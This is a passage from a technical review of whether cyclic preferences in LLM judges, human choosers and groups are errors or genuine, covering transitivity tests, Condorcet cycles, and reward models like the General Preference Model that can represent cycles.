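The factual tasks raise a bigger problem for interpreting the rankings as criteria. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but it comes 41st in DeepSeek-R1 14B's dominant ranking of cities and third in two less common ones. These rankings don't reflect different views of what a large population is. Chawla and colleagues call this pattern structured confusion and reserve the idea of plural values for the subjective tasks. But the same statistical model fits both kinds of task, so a good fit doesn't show whether a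 judge's inconsistency comes from legitimate criteria or recurring mistakes. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise correlated between items could look like several rankings.

### Testing a fixed ranking on gambles

Psychologists who study human choice have long had to distinguish noisy choices based on a fixed ranking from real violations of transitivity. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that any claim of a violation needs "evidence beyond a reasonable doubt". Psychologists have developed order-constrained tests, which compare a model that allows only transitive win rates with one that allows any win rates.

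Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, applied such tests to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used sets of five gambles, some of which the psychologist Amos Tversky had designed in 1969 to produce cycles in people's choices. In one set, the chance of winning rises from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize falls from $5.00 to $4.00. A person may use different criteria for different pairs, taking the larger prize when the gambles are neighbours with similar odds, and the better odds when they are further apart.

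Each model chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, ten in each order, for each of six ways of writing the numbers. Song and colleagues tested weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture model, which allows the chooser to draw a different ranking each time.

The test statistic is a Bayes factor, the probability of the observed choices under the transitive model divided by their probability under the unrestricted one. Only about 12% of all possible sets of win rates for five items satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. If the choices clearly fall inside that region, the factor can reach about 8, because the transitive model puts all its prior probability there. If they clearly fall outside, it drops towards zero. Song and colleagues count a factor below 0.316 as a violation and treat anything between 0.316 and 3.16 as inconclusive. If a gamble loses 11 of 20 choices against a lower-ranked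 one, the factor barely moves, whereas a count of majority cycles could change completely.

Of 600 tests, 11 found a violation, ten of the mixture model and one of weak stochastic transitivity. Seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and all 11 came from models that Meta had tuned for chat or instructions. Six occurred when the prompt gave odds as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign, so they depended at least partly on formatting.

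The low number of violations isn't strong evidence that these models have preferences. A model that always named the first gamble would choose each gamble in a pair 10 times out of 20. Win rates of one half for every pair lie at the centre of the region that the mixture model allows, so the first-gamble model would pass easily. This may partly explain why the untuned base models fitted the mixture model so well.

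Newer models are also mostly transitive on economic choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), the lowest transitivity score was 0.957, for Qwen 3 8B, while OpenAI's frontier models and Llama 3.1 70B had a perfect score of 1.

### Testing a fixed ranking on moral choices

Results for moral choices were less tidy. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model read two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse, and chose the worse one. The descriptions covered seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness and physical care, at six levels of severity.

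A revised version of the gambles study removed sampling noise by prompting the model to answer only "1" or "2" and reading the probability it gives each token, instead of estimating that probability from repeated answers. A model with a noisy but fixed ranking will always give probabilities that fit the ranking, so any majority cycle is a real property of the model's choices under that prompt.

Wasson and colleagues tested three models of transitive choice:

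- The weak utility model requires one ranking in which the higher item has a probability of at least 0.5 in every pair. It is weak stochastic transitivity under another name.
- The high certainty model requires the same with a probability of at least 0.9.
- The general random utility model is the mixture model, in which the chooser may draw any ranking each time.

Five language models, six levels of severity and two presentation orders gave 60 sets of choices among seven principles. Of these, 36 satisfied the weak utility model, 13 the general random utility model and 8 the high certainty model, with GPT-5.2 producing six of those 8. If coin flips decided the pairs, only 0.24% of sets would fit a ranking, so the models' choices were much more consistent than chance. But the 24 sets that failed the weak utility model each contained at least one majority cycle that can't be sampling noise.

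Position bias could still have caused some of those cycles, because the researchers tested each presentation order separately. In 8 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, the choices fitted a ranking in one order but not the other. Going by the totals, 14 combinations fitted a ranking in both orders and 8 in neither. Those last 8 are the most likely to contain cycles with some other cause, although the cycles may have differed between the two orders.

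The rankings were even less stable. In 26 of the 30 combinations, reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the violations. On one set, Grok ranked harm to physical care as the worst violation in one order and sixth of seven in the other.

The 13 passes out of 60 for the general random utility model don't necessarily contradict Chawla and colleagues, whose mixture is a special case of that model, because the two studies set different standards. Chawla and colleagues test whether several rankings predict better than one, while Wasson and colleagues test whether the probabilities fit some mixture exactly. If A beats B and B beats C 99% of the time each, a mixture requires A to beat C at least 98% of the time. A model that gives 97% fails despite being almost perfectly consistent, while a cycle in which each win rate is 60% passes. A failure is therefore evidence against randomly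 drawn rankings, but it doesn't mean that there is a cycle.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each language model's probabilities over all 12 of its sets, four of the five no longer violated either the weak utility model or the general random utility model. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. An average of mixtures of rankings is also a mixture of rankings, so if every set satisfies the general random utility model, the average must too. The average can also satisfy it when individual sets don't. For the weak utility model, averaging can either create or remove violations.

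### When the judge supplies the reward

The remedy depends on the cause. If cycles come from random error, a developer can collect more verdicts per pair and fit scores to them. Any remaining noise makes training less efficient, but better responses still get higher rewards on average.

Near-ties do little harm when the goal is a ranking, as Brocai and Becker argue, but training can magnify the small score differences within them. Because GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group, three responses with scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 receive the same adjusted rewards as three with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The language model therefore learns as strongly from an arbitrary order among near-equal answers as from a clear one. If position bias decides the near-ties, always showing one answer first also gives it a systematic advantage. Showing each pair in both orders removes that advantage,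 but GRPO still magnifies small differences.

If a judge's cycles come from several criteria, collecting more verdicts measures the conflict more precisely but doesn't resolve it. Converting the verdicts into scores blends the criteria, with weights that the developer didn't choose. For a factual question, one of the rankings may be wrong, as with Denver, and the developer would want to remove it. For a moral question, the minority ranking may be one that some users hold. The developer can't tell from the verdicts alone which situation applies.

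### The missing test

No test has yet settled whether judges' cycles come from using several criteria. The work on near-ties shows that judges are inconsistent in close comparisons, but criteria that matter only in those comparisons would produce the same pattern. Chawla and colleagues show that several rankings can predict choices better than one, but they do not identify what the rankings represent. Wasson and colleagues rule out sampling noise, but presentation order may have affected many of their cycles.

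A more direct test would start with chatbot responses that a judge has already put in a cycle and collect enough independent verdicts, with each pair shown in both orders, to see whether the majority preferences still form a cycle in the same direction. The judge would then repeat the comparisons using one criterion at a time, such as accuracy. If the cycle comes from using several criteria, it should disappear under each single criterion and return when the judge is free to choose among them. None of these studies does both steps. The closest is Xu and colleagues' checklist experiment, in which GPT-4-Turbo produced 23 cycles both with and without a fixed list of questions for each instruction. But a judge given several questions can still weigh them differently from pair to pair.

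Such a test takes more computation when the judge reasons before answering. The verdict comes after the reasoning, so its probability can't be read from the first token. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off for this reason, and they leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more transitive. With a reasoning judge, a developer would have to estimate each win rate from repeated runs, and testing a cycle among close responses could take thousands of runs.

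## Whether human preferences contain cycles

Developers use language models as judges in place of people, so whether a judge's cycles count as errors depends partly on whether people's preferences also contain cycles. A cycle could come from one person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, or from a group whose members each have a consistent ranking but disagree with one another. Psychologists have argued about cycles in individuals since the 1950s. Groups can certainly have cycles, but it is unclear how often they do.

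### Ignoring small differences

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that in many economic situations utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately, because a utility function requires transitivity. But Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, listed seven experiments, including May's, and noted that none had found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. He therefore designed choices that he expected to produce such a violation.

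He started with a sensible way of hiring. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that the test is imprecise, and so treats IQ scores within three points of each other as equal and picks the more experienced candidate. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 106, 109 and 112, and six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, both on experience, but also prefers the third to the first, because the third's IQ is six points higher.

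Tversky's five gambles, which Song and colleagues later gave to language models, work the same way. Tversky printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chance of winning only as the shaded part of a disc, so the 1/24 difference between neighbouring gambles was hard to see. He expected people to ignore these small differences but not the larger ones.

He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed this pattern in a short trial. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. This is how one of them chose:

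| Choice | Share of 20 choices |
|---|---|
| $5.00 gamble over $4.75 gamble | 75% |
| $4.75 gamble over $4.50 gamble | 85% |
| $4.50 gamble over $4.25 gamble | 80% |
| $4.25 gamble over $4.00 gamble | 85% |
| $4.00 gamble over $5.00 gamble | 85% |

Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and Tversky's test found the violation significant for five of them.

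The effect depended on how he spaced the gambles. He gave the screening questions to another 36 students, and 13 showed the pattern. When he widened the gaps between the odds, only six did, which is about what coin flips would produce.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Among the 15 students who passed the screening, 31% of triples were intransitive, compared with 20% expected from the best-fitting transitive model. None of the students had noticed their cycles. When one saw the cycles in his choices, he said "I must have made a mistake somewhere." When Tversky explained the rule of ignoring small differences, the same student called it "a reasonable way to make choices." Asking people may therefore not settle whether their cycles are errors.

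### Comparing one attribute at a time

The employer discards information, since a two-point difference in IQ counts for nothing. Tversky also showed that cycles can arise when a person uses all the information. Suppose someone marks the three answers about the wine stain from 0 to 2 on three attributes:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
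| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Every answer has three marks in total, so a person who adds up the marks has no preference among them. Now suppose the person compares two answers attribute by attribute and squares each difference, so that large differences count disproportionately. A gains 4 over B for accuracy and loses 1 each for brevity and warmth, so A wins by 2. The same calculation has B beating C by 2 and C beating A by 2.

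Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, a rule of this type is always transitive only if each difference counts in proportion to its size, which amounts to giving each option a single score. With two attributes, large differences can count for disproportionately more, but they must do so in the same way for both attributes.

He expected people to score each option as a whole when they see options one at a time, and to compare options attribute by attribute when the information is presented that way. His example was political campaigns, in which candidates either present their whole programmes in turn or debate one issue after another. An annotation form with successive questions about which response is more accurate, clearer and friendlier resembles the debate, so it may encourage cycles that rating each response on its own would not.

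### A person whose ranking varies

Regenwetter and colleagues question whether Tversky's participants had cyclic preferences. In their example, a student lets his adviser choose between two meeting places. In 30 choices between each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. The student thinks she is irrational, but she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is consistent on any given day but changes from day to day.

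This mixture model, which Song and colleagues and Wasson and colleagues applied to language models, allows the chooser to use a different ranking each time, but it limits how strong a cycle can be. Any ranking of Tversky's five gambles agrees with at most four of the five choices in the table above, so the model's five win rates can't add up to more than 4. The participant's rates add up to 4.10. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error of that sum is about 0.19, so chance could easily explain the excess.

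Regenwetter and colleagues checked all such limits together for each participant. Six of the eight fell outside the region that the mixture model allows, but only one significantly. They also note that Tversky's significance test assumed a standard chi-squared distribution, which doesn't apply when the best-fitting transitive model lies on the edge of what transitivity allows. Iverson and Falmagne redid the test with the correct distribution in 1985, and only one of Tversky's violations remained significant.

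Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction. Okahara and colleagues still cited Tversky in 2026 as documenting intransitive human judgement. However, a 2005 Bayesian reanalysis by Myung and colleagues favoured Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the reanalysis left the mixture model out of the comparison.

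They then looked at 107 data sets that pooled choices across many people, mostly from studies of intransitivity. Twelve fell outside the allowed region, four of them significantly, about as many as chance would produce. But pooled data can pass this test and still contain a majority cycle, as the adviser's choices do, so the result is evidence about the consistency of individuals, not of majorities.

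Their own experiment repeated Tversky's with 18 students and no screening. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set used Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars, another used gambles with equal expected values, and the third offered prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Of the 54 data sets, one for each student and set of gambles, two violated the mixture model significantly, both from the same student.

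The experiment also supplies a cycle rate per triple for people. Regenwetter and colleagues took each student's first verdict on every pair as one set of ten verdicts, the second verdicts as another, and so on, and counted the cyclic triples. Dividing their counts by the 200 triples per student and set gives these rates:

| Gambles | Average cycle rate per triple | Range across students |
|---|---|---|
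| Tversky's, in 2007 dollars | 10.9% | 0–24% |
| Equal expected value | 11.5% | 0–27.5% |
| Non-cash prizes | 2.7% | 0–12% |

Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triples. People who judge each pair once produce cycles at rates similar to those of some language model judges, although these gambles are unlike chatbot responses and two of the sets of gambles were built to make choices hard. Nearly all the data fitted a mixture of consistent rankings, so most of these cycles don't show that a student held a cyclic preference.

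### Objections to the reanalysis

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, criticised the test for looking only at how often each option wins. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all days, and the exact reverse on the other half. Every win rate is 50%, so the choices fit the mixture model perfectly, yet the three choices from any single day form a cycle. Win rates are sufficient only if the choices are independent of each other, which Birnbaum doubted. Regenwetter and his colleagues answered in *Reply* (Cha, Choi et al., 2013) that Birnbaum's tests of independence had unknown error rates and that their results did not replicate within participants.

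The test may also lack the statistical power to detect small violations. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 choosers with win rates drawn at random from outside the allowed region, and their test detected 77% of them. Win rates drawn this way usually lie far outside the region. A person who follows Tversky's rule but sometimes makes mistakes would lie much closer to it, like the participant whose rates add up to 4.10. If those were his true rates, it would take about 290 choices per pair, instead of 20, to put the sum two standard errors above 4.

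Birnbaum (2010) tested the family of rules that includes Tversky's and found that few people's choices fitted any of them. But Butler and Pogrebna (2018) published evidence of predictable intransitivity. Birnbaum reanalysed their evidence with a model that assumes fixed preferences within a session and estimates how often people make errors. He disagrees with their method more than with their finding. In their reply, *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, Butler and Pogrebna note that his results generally support theirs. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024) were still comparing explanations for the violations.

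So a researcher who chooses the options carefully can probably get some people to choose in cycles. It's much less clear that ordinary annotators have stable cyclic preferences among responses that weren't designed to provoke cycles. One student in 18 is weak evidence of stable cycles even among gambles that were designed to provoke them.

### Majority cycles among consistent people

The question is simpler for groups, because a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if every voter is consistent, as Condorcet described in 1785. Three readers of the wine-stain answers can produce this cycle, as the three voting reward models did, if one ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and the third C, A, B. The two-thirds limit on cycles from varying rankings applies here too, so a cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time can't come only from disagreement among consistent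 readers.

How often majority preferences form a cycle depends on how people's rankings are distributed. If three readers each pick one of the six possible rankings of three items at random, there are 216 equally likely combinations. For a cycle, the first reader can have any ranking, the second must have one of the two others from the same rotation, and the third must have the one that remains. This gives 6 × 2 × 1 = 12 combinations, or 5.6%.

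With very many readers, the probability rises to about 8.8%. The three majority margins then follow a joint normal distribution. Any two of them, such as A over B and B over C, have a correlation of −1/3, because two of the six rankings agree with both or neither and four agree with only one. The probability that all three margins have the same sign is

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088

This is much lower than the 25% for coin flips because each reader's own choices are consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, instead randomly drew the shares of the population holding each of the six rankings, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

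### When people disagree along one dimension

Real preferences aren't random, and some kinds of disagreement rule out cycles entirely. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer differ only in length, and each reader has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length. Then no reader ranks the medium answer last, because it is always closer to their ideal than one of the others.

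If a majority prefers the short answer to the medium one, those readers must rank the answers short, medium, long, because they don't put the medium answer last. The same majority therefore prefers short to long, so the short answer beats both others and there is no cycle. The same reasoning applies if a majority prefers long to medium. If neither majority exists, the medium answer beats both others, leaving ties aside. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. In a larger set with single-peaked preferences, the argument applies to every three answers, and a longer cycle would have to contain a cycle of three, so there are no cycles of any length.

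In Condorcet's example, each answer is some reader's last choice, so there is no middle answer that every reader prefers to at least one of the others. This can happen only if readers disagree on more than one dimension, such as accuracy, brevity and warmth, or if some readers dislike compromises and prefer both a very short and a very thorough answer to a medium one.

Most ballots record only a first choice, which doesn't reveal the majorities between the other candidates, so elections usually don't help to measure how common majority cycles are. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as an example of a cycle in real data. Surveys that ask about every pair are more informative. The 303 Vienna students in Cattelan's review compared all 15 pairs of six universities, with one comparison missing for 91 of them. The majorities fit a single ranking: London, Paris, St. Gallen,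 Barcelona, Milan, Stockholm. None of the 20 triples is a cycle, whereas random rankings would give one or two on average.

St. Gallen beat Milan by only 140 to 135. If three of the students who chose St. Gallen had chosen Milan instead, St. Gallen, Barcelona and Milan would have formed a cycle, though a tiny one. *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count* (Zwicker, 1991) splits an election's pairwise margins into the same two components as HodgeRank, and the cyclic component measures the tendency towards a Condorcet paradox. For the students' net margins, the cyclic component accounts for less than 1% of the squared size, compared with all of it in Condorcet's example.

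### Cycles as responses multiply

A language model can write far more responses to a prompt than there are candidates in an election, and Liu and colleagues study what happens as the number of responses grows. They use a weaker condition than the Bradley-Terry model, requiring only that a reward model give the higher score to whichever of two responses the majority prefers. If there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

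They then prove that, with at least three labellers who rank n responses, the probability of a majority cycle somewhere in the set is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast.

A short argument shows why this happens when three labellers rank responses at random. If we divide the responses into separate groups of three, the rankings within each group are independent of those in the others, and each group forms a cycle with probability 1/18. With n groups, the probability that none forms a cycle is (17/18)^n. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least about 85% with 99 responses (33 groups) and above 99% with 300. The true probabilities are higher because cycles can also form among responses from different groups.

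The theorem depends on several assumptions about the labellers:

- Each labeller has a strict ranking of all n responses, without ties or cycles.
- Labellers arrive at their rankings independently, from the same distribution.
- In one version of the theorem, every ranking is equally likely.
- In the other version, rankings follow the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight, and a labeller fills the ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed limits however many responses there are.

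Annotators don't choose rankings at random. GPT-4o agreed with people 69% of the time in *LFQA-HP-1M*, and no judge could predict random choices better than a coin flip.

The Luce version allows some responses to be better than others, which greatly affects how often cycles occur in small sets. If the weights are 1, 1.5 and 2.25, a labeller prefers the better of two neighbouring responses 60% of the time, and three labellers produce a cycle 4.2% of the time, compared with 5.6% when the weights are equal. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, they produce a cycle about once in 14,000 cases. Because the theorem caps the weights, many responses must have similar weights once the set is large enough, and most cycles come from those responses. This is plausible for a strong model that writes hundreds of similar answers, but less so for a few answers of which one is wrong.

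Under the Luce model, the probability that a labeller ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so a scalar reward model could represent the preferences of the whole population of labellers exactly. That population has no majority cycle, though it is evenly split if the weights are equal. The cycles in the theorem appear only in the votes of a limited panel. With weights of 1, 1.5 and 2.25, a panel of 301 labellers would almost never produce one.

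Liu and colleagues conclude that "human preferences cannot be accurately captured by a reward model with high probability." Under their assumptions, this is true of a panel's majority votes but not of the population the panel is drawn from. A cycle in the panel's votes is real if its members are the only people who matter, as on a committee. If they are a sample of users, the cycle is sampling error, and more labellers would remove it.

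Under the Luce model, everyone's ranking is a noisy version of the same order. The model therefore also leaves out distinct groups of people who want different things, the most likely source of lasting majority cycles. If Condorcet's three readers stood for three such groups of equal size, no number of extra labellers would remove the cycle. Because the model leaves out these groups, the theorem can't show how common such disagreement is.

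### What preference datasets can show

Researchers working on language model training often claim that human preferences are cyclic. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a training algorithm, refers to "the intransitive preferences we frequently see in practice." Whether a dataset can support such a claim depends on how its developers collected it.

| Data collected for each prompt | Can reveal a cycle in one person | Can reveal a majority cycle |
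|---|---|---|
| One pair, from one labeller | No | No |
| One ranking of several responses, from one labeller | No | No |
| Rankings of the same responses, from several labellers | No | Yes |
| Every pair among three or more responses, with different people judging each pair | No | Yes |
| Every pair, several times each, from the same people | Yes | Yes |

Much preference data falls into the first two rows. Like a ranking, one person's scores always put the responses in an order. Several people's scores for the same responses can still contain a majority cycle, but averaging the scores hides it.

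Picking a favourite from a set also hides cycles. Economists treat such a choice as a series of comparisons between the favourite and each other option. Cattelan points out that these comparisons never took place, so nobody can observe an inconsistency in them. The same applies when a user picks the best of four drafts and the developer records three wins for it.

Regenwetter and colleagues warn that forcing people to choose between options they find equally good pushes win rates towards one half, where small samples often produce artificial majority cycles. They recommend letting people express no preference, an option Chatbot Arena offers.

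Chatbot Arena's votes could show a cycle between chatbots, in which visitors prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. They can't show a cycle on a single prompt, because each vote compares only two answers to a prompt the visitor chose. A cycle between chatbots could appear in the win counts for each pair, but not in the site's published ratings, which give each chatbot one score. Many chatbots are close in strength, so some cycles would appear by chance, and an analyst would need to compare the number of cycles with the number found in votes simulated from a Bradley-Terry model. Even a real cycle might come from differences in prompts instead of people's tastes, for example if programmers tended to vote on one pair of chatbots and novelists on another.

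Repeated human comparisons of three or more responses to the same prompt are hard to find, but collecting them would not take many votes. If a prompt divides people as evenly as in Condorcet's example, each response beats the next two-thirds of the time, and 36 votes per pair put each majority two standard errors above an even split. A weaker cycle with 55% majorities needs about 400 votes per pair. Having each person judge all three pairs would also help distinguish cycles that come from disagreement between consistent people from cycles in individuals' own choices. Asking the same people again some weeks later would show whether their individual cycles recur.

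## Preference models built to represent cycles

A scalar reward model gets at most two of the three comparisons in a cyclic triple right, however much data a developer collects. A pairwise preference model can get all three right, but it has to read every pair. Some researchers have looked for a model in between, which reads each response once, as a scalar model does, but describes it with several numbers instead of one. Such models can represent cycles, but it is harder to show that this ability makes them better at predicting what people prefer.

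### Statistical forerunners

In 2005 Causeur and Husson extended the Bradley-Terry model by giving each item a point on a plane instead of a score on a line. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) describe the model in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*. The size of a pair's log-odds score is the distance between the two points, and its sign depends on which item won most of their comparisons in the data. Three points at the corners of a triangle can therefore form a cycle. But the model can't predict the winner of a pair that nobody has compared. It also can't reproduce some cycles, such as the earlier example with log-odds scores of 4.0, 0.2 and 2.0, because no triangle has sides of those lengths.

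Chen and Joachims proposed the blade-chest model in 2016, with competitions such as online games in mind. Each player has two lists of numbers, a blade for attack and a chest for defence. In the version that multiplies the lists,

s(A, B) = blade(A) · chest(B) − blade(B) · chest(A) + r(A) − r(B)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The last two terms are ordinary Bradley-Terry scores. If each list contains a single number, the other two terms are the disc game described earlier, with the blade as x and the chest as y.

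Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, combined each player's blade and chest vectors into one vector. They scored a pair of players by multiplying the two players' vectors through a learned weight matrix. The matrix must be antisymmetric so that swapping the players flips the sign of the score, and they ensured this by subtracting the transpose of an unconstrained matrix from the matrix itself. The blade-chest model without the r terms is a special case, and preference embeddings for language models use the same algebra.

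According to Makhijani and Ugander, the blade-chest model performs well when the lists are about as long as the number of players, but then it has roughly as many parameters as there are pairs. With short lists, its advantage over Bradley-Terry is modest. They propose a simpler model that gives each item an odd number of attribute scores. Random noise is added to the scores, and the item that scores higher on more attributes wins the comparison. This model produces cycles in the same way as the three reward models that voted on three responses. With three attributes, it can match any set of win probabilities among three items.

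### Why cycles make fitting harder

Bradley-Terry scores are easy to fit because the model's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed choices, is concave. Every local maximum of a concave function is a global maximum, so a fitting procedure that keeps increasing the log-likelihood reaches the best fit. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no model with a fixed set of parameters per item can both have a concave log-likelihood and represent cycles.

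Their proof uses midpoints, but averaging over the whole cycle gives a shorter one. Let f(A, B) be the probability that A beats B, as a function of the two items' parameters, and suppose that the logarithm of f is concave. Suppose also that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time. Let M be an item whose parameters are the average of the three. Averaging the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A) gives the pair (M, M), so concavity requires

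f(M, M) ≥ [f(A, B) × f(B, C) × f(C, A)]^(1/3) > 0.5

But an item must beat an identical copy of itself exactly half the time, so the cycle is impossible.

This matters less for reward models than for the statisticians' models, because training a neural network is not a concave problem in its weights even when the network outputs a single score. Still, the theorem rules out the guarantee that made single scores attractive.

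### How the General Preference Model works

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to language models in their General Preference Model (GPM). To compare responses, it does the following:

1. A language model reads the prompt and one response. A small layer turns its internal state at the end of the response into a vector of 2, 4, 6 or 8 numbers, rescaled to length 1.
2. Each pair of numbers serves as the coordinates, x and y, of a point in a plane. A vector of eight numbers gives a point in each of four planes.
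3. Another small layer reads only the prompt and outputs a scale for each plane, which can be zero but not negative.
4. For responses A and B, the model calculates x(A) · y(B) − y(A) · x(B) in each plane, multiplies it by the plane's scale, and adds up the results.
5. Dividing the sum by a constant, 0.1 in the experiments, gives the log-odds score, and the logistic function turns this into a probability.

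Zhang and colleagues call the calculation in step 4 a skew-symmetric product, because swapping A and B reverses its sign. The model processes each response separately, so it has no position bias and doesn't need to run each pair in both orders. Comparing ten responses takes ten passes through the language model, plus a few multiplications for each of the 45 pairs. The drawback is that the language model never processes two responses together, so it can't detect, for example, that they contradict each other on a date.

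When there is only one plane, the product is the sine of the angle from A to B. The three evenly spaced responses in the earlier disc-game example correspond to vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. If the prompt's scale is 1 and the model skips the division by 0.1, each response beats the next with a log-odds score of 0.87, or a probability of 0.70, which gives the symmetric cycle that a scalar model can't represent. With the division by 0.1, the same angles give probabilities above 99.9% at that scale, and the scale must be about 0.1 to bring them back to 70%.

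The same plane can also represent a ranking. If the vectors point at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, A beats B and B beats C, each with a score of 0.5, and A beats C with a score of 0.87. A response beats every response less than 180 degrees ahead of it, so any three responses within a half-circle have a consistent order.

When the vectors lie in a plane, the loss can also have false valleys, which correspond to the false peaks that the concavity theorem allows. Suppose the comparisons follow a 70% cycle and all three vectors start out pointing the same way. Every predicted probability is then 0.5 and the average loss is 0.69. Spreading the vectors 120 degrees apart would reduce the loss to 0.61, but any small change in the angles between them increases it. A training method that only takes small downhill steps would therefore never find the cycle from there, though in practice a language model starts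 with different vectors for different texts.

Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors like these can reproduce any table of log-odds scores. For n responses, each response gets a vector with two halves. One half has a 1 in that response's own position and zeros elsewhere, and the other lists its log-odds scores against all the responses, each divided by two. Multiplying the vectors for A and B then gives s(A, B), with half coming from each vector. The proof works by copying the whole table into the vectors, so it needs 2n numbers per response, or n with a more compact construction when n is even. The trained models use at most eight.

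The formula also includes Bradley-Terry as a special case. If every vector is (r, 1), where r is the response's score, the product is r(A) − r(B). The trained models rescale every vector to length 1, so within a single plane they can only approximate this. They can come close by keeping the vectors within a narrow angle and using a large scale.

### A perfect score on constructed cycles

To test whether GPM can learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built some from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses that a language model rated for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to a prompt that formed a cycle when different criteria decided different pairs. For instance, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on truthfulness. The resulting four data sets contain 216 to 363 instances each. They then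 trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on this data, once as a scalar reward model and once as a GPM.

| Criteria used in the cycle | Bradley-Terry accuracy | GPM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

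Zhang and colleagues' description of the Bradley-Terry model as performing like a random guess fits only the third data set. If the test pairs cover complete cycles, a scalar model can score at most 66.7%. On the other three data sets, the Bradley-Terry model came within about five points of that limit.

GPM's perfect score shows that it can store cycles and that training can find them, but not that it can predict a cycle on a new prompt. The test pairs were not used in training, but they came from the same data set, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe any held-out prompts. The models went through the data 50 times, and a model that sees the same prompts that often can memorise where each response belongs on the circle.

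These cycles are also artificial. The researchers made the labels cyclic by switching criteria between pairs, and nobody preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Zhang and colleagues add two examples meant to show cycles without a change of criteria. In one, a user asks for the history of an arts centre in Mississippi. Response A mixes in facts about other institutions, B describes the right institution but with significant errors, and C is thorough but describes a different institution. They explain the cycle by saying that some evaluators prefer B to C and others prefer C to A, which is a disagreement between people. The ratings they print don't support a cycle either.

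| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

C has the highest total and wins more criteria than it loses against each of the others. B beats C only on truthfulness, where it got full marks despite its errors. In the second example, about a school cooking competition, the claim that A beats B is also based on a single criterion, and B is ahead on the other three.

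### Why RewardBench can't credit cycles

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPM on ordinary preference data. They trained GPM and Bradley-Terry models on about 80,000 pairs from a public collection, then used RewardBench to measure how often each model picked the better of two responses. With Gemma 2B, the best GPM averaged 82.3%, compared with 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 91.9% and 90.6%.

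RewardBench can't show that preferences are partly cyclic, because each item is one pair of responses with an agreed winner, and a cycle needs at least three responses. A model that gives each response a single score could get every item right by scoring all the winners 1 and all the losers 0.

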